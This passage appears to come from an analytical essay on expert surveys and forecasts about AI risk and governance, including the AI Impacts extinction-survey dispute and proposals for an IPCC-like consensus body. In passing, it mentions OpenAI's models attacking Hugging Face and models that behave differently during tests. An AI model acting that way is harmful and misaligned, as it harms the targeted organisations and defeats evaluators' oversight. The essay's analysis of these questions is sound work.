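Several sponsors also have a position. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, supported the security survey. Balbontin acknowledges surveying a network of organisations that share pro-innovation principles. A sponsor's outlook is most likely to affect which questions a survey contains. Balbontin's questionnaire covered quantum computers and fusion energy but had no question on whether AI needs more regulation. Three quarters of these mostly pro-market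 think tanks agreed with the closest statement, that policymakers give too little attention to cyber risks.

Much of the evidence is also out of date. Pew, the UCL team and the European Delphi collected their answers in 2024. CFR closed its survey on 16 June 2026, weeks before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and months before the White House accord. It isn't clear how those events would have changed the answers. Experts had reason to trust companies less after the incidents, but also to expect more regulation after the bills that followed.

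### The dispute over the AI Impacts survey

Half of the respondents to one question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* then collected objections from other researchers.

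Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey because many questions were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. In some, respondents had to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task would eventually exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the survey didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that busy senior people ignore emailed survey invitations, which would leave junior people overrepresented in the sample. Other critics noted that some of AI Impacts' funders had supported campaigns on existential risk.

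Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that at least one survey should measure whether researchers believe in existential risk. She pointed out that she had written a leading piece on the arguments against it. Her team had also invited people from six publication venues instead of two, to answer an earlier complaint that it had heard from too few researchers.

The survey itself contains the best evidence on how much wording matters, because Grace and colleagues gave different versions of some questions to random groups:

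- **Tasks or occupations.** Respondents put a 50% chance on machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but on machines being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so the dates should have been close.
- **Years or probabilities.** Some respondents had to name the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task. Others had to give probabilities for fixed dates. The 50% point was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 years away with the second.
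- **Extinction.** Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

Grace and colleagues cannot fully explain the 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations, unlike the one about tasks, came after others on particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

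O'Donovan and colleagues, who also criticised the AI Impacts survey, asked an open question instead, and only 3.4% of answers named existential risk as the main worry. The two results are compatible, since someone can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about fake news. A journalist could report that AI researchers fear extinction or that they don't, depending on which survey they used.

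The critics were right that a single figure on extinction makes a poor headline. But AI Impacts varied the wording of its questions at random, which let it measure how much wording affects the answers. Most survey researchers acknowledge this problem but don't measure it. A survey on governance could do the same as AI Impacts by asking half its respondents about "robust global governance" and the other half about a treaty in force between named countries.

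### Why the percentages cannot be averaged

CFR found that 5% of experts expected domestic institutions to keep pace with AI. In the European Delphi, 28% thought robust global governance likely. The median expert on the LEAP panel saw a 50% chance that a major government would restrict an AI release by 2030. Averaging these figures would be meaningless because the events and dates differ, and the first two are shares of people while the third is a probability.

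The share of experts who call an outcome likely can change greatly even when their estimates change only slightly. Suppose all ten members of a panel put the chance of a treaty at 45%, and each uses "likely" to mean more than 50%. The share calling the treaty likely is 0%, but it rises to 100% if each member raises their estimate to 55%.

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Two people can give the same figure while holding opposite views of regulation, because each estimate includes a guess about how well governments will handle AI. Estimates also vary widely, and Field cites one researcher who puts the chance at 99% and another who puts it below 1%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that there is no standard way to calculate the figure and that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation.

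Two experts could both estimate a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. One might think the chance would be 50% without regulation, but see an 80% chance that regulation will be adopted and remove the danger. The other might think the chance is 10% whatever governments do. The average of their estimates is also 10%, which doesn't show that the first has great confidence in regulation and the second has none.

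### How good are experts at forecasting?

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting economic and political predictions from experts and checking which came true. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that the results, published in 2005, showed specialists doing barely better than random guessing. Tetlock also found that experts who explained everything through one big idea did worse than those who drew on many. "Technology always outruns the law" and "regulation always catches up in the end" are both big ideas of this kind.

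Some people do forecast well, and Tetlock later called the best of them superforecasters. ForecastBench, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a score of 50 to someone who calls every event 50-50 and 100 to someone who is always certain and always right. According to Harford, an ordinary person scores 62.8, the best specialised AI system 68.8 and a typical superforecaster 68.9, which is still closer to the score for guessing than to a perfect score.

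They have done worse on AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. It seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

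Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a different set of predictions and found that the median forecast was mostly close. For FrontierMath, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The clear miss was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where AI scored 20 points above the median forecast. Accuracy therefore varied by forecaster group and by test.

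Todd scored predictions about AI's abilities, company revenue and the economy, not laws or treaties. Most forecasters underestimated the technology, but they were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output so far. If institutions also change about as slowly as people expect, while AI advances faster, they will fall further behind AI than the experts predicted. But faster progress can also make governments act sooner, as it did in June 2026, when the United States restricted Anthropic's models.

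### Forecasts of laws and treaties

Few forecasts about AI policy have been precise enough to score, and many are not yet due, such as the predictions CFR's respondents made about 2035. One useful exception is a yearly list of predictions that its publishers grade a year later, most recently State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026). But only some of the predictions concern policy, and one in the 2026 list is about a rule that Visa or Mastercard might introduce. In 2023 the publishers correctly predicted that global AI governance would make little progress beyond voluntary commitments over the next year.

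Campbell's forecast of narrow cooperation between the United States and China also held up. The European Delphi panel doubted that governments would soon restrict large models severely, and as of June 2026 they had not.

These successes are weaker evidence of skill than they seem, because most of them are predictions that little would happen. Someone who had forecast "no binding AI treaty in force this year" every year since 2023 would have a perfect record without knowing anything about AI. A better test would be whether experts can predict the exceptions, such as the month in which a government suddenly acts. Superforecasters have a poor record on AI progress, but they may have an advantage here because they built their reputation on predicting events like elections, votes and treaties.

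Predicting whether a rule would work is harder, because it requires a conditional forecast of how much the rule would reduce harm if a legislature adopted it. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such forecasts among the remaining challenges for AI systems that now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions. Nobody can score the forecast if the law never passes, and even if it does, someone has to work out how much harm there would have been without it. Experts' judgements about effectiveness are therefore the least tested, though they may matter most to a legislator choosing between two bills.

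### Can pessimism fulfil itself?

Harford notes that predictions are often attempts to shape the future. If officials believe an AI treaty is impossible, they may not send negotiators or pay engineers to develop inspection equipment. The treaty then fails, and the pessimists appear to have been right. Distrust between rival states can be self-fulfilling in the same way.

Pessimistic forecasts can also prove wrong because they prompt people to act. In March 1963, as part of a campaign to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that "unless we are successful" there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. Governments then negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and by 1975 only six countries had tested a nuclear device. The treaty was not the only reason the number stayed low.

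The surveys contain some evidence that doubt does not stop people from trying. More of the American security practitioners wanted arms control agreements on AI than rated international coordination effective. But supporting a policy in a questionnaire takes little effort, and doubt may be more discouraging to a minister who has to choose which negotiations to staff.

The effect probably depends on what the pessimism is about. A government that hears the AI Office has too few engineers can fund more of them, but one that hears no law can keep up with AI may decide not to try. A single low forecast doesn't show whether the obstacle is difficulty or neglect. Experts could reduce the risk by giving two forecasts, as Kennedy's warning implied, one for if governments carry on as they are and one for if they make a serious effort. Saeri and colleagues asked for both in their study of AI risks.

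### A standing process for consensus

Chatham House's *How AI could change the world* (2026) asks six experts the same questions, including how to regulate AI and whether other countries should try to compete with the United States and China. This makes their views easier to compare than separate essays would, but six people are too few to show what the field believes, and they weren't asked to resolve their disagreements.

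Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that no institution builds scientific consensus on what the evidence about AI means. Universities and companies produce evidence, and the *International AI Safety Report* summarises it. Bommasani considers the AI summits too political and too general for the detailed work of reaching agreement, and wants NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, to take this on because researchers respect it and it drew more than 16,000 people in 2024.

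The model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors, considering subject, region and gender. The authors meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement by argument rather than by vote. Where they cannot agree, they describe the disagreement in standard terms tied to probabilities. "Likely", for example, means a chance of at least 66%. Defining terms this way would remove one of the main ambiguities in surveys of AI experts.

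NeurIPS has two weaknesses for this job. Bommasani acknowledges that it depends heavily on the AI industry for funding, but thinks conflict-of-interest rules could manage the problem. It is also a conference of AI researchers, who can agree on what a safety test detects but have no special knowledge of how a regulator wins a case, so a consensus on policy would also need lawyers, economists and regulators. An AI body would also have to issue short findings every few months, whereas the IPCC has completed six full assessments in more than 35 years.

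The IPCC also partly inspired the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. When the panel's function was still unclear, Bommasani wrote that President Trump's remarks at the UN in September 2025 might jeopardize its role. A UN panel can include countries that surveys have mostly missed, but governments that dislike its findings can more easily dismiss them as political.

Such a body could settle narrow questions, such as whether an outside evaluator can reliably detect a model that behaves differently during tests. It could not remove disagreements about values, such as how much risk is worth taking for faster medical research. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation, and the body could adopt a similar practice. If its members forecast each year whether a few events in AI law will happen by a set date,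 and published their scores, legislators would begin to learn whose judgement of governance to trust.
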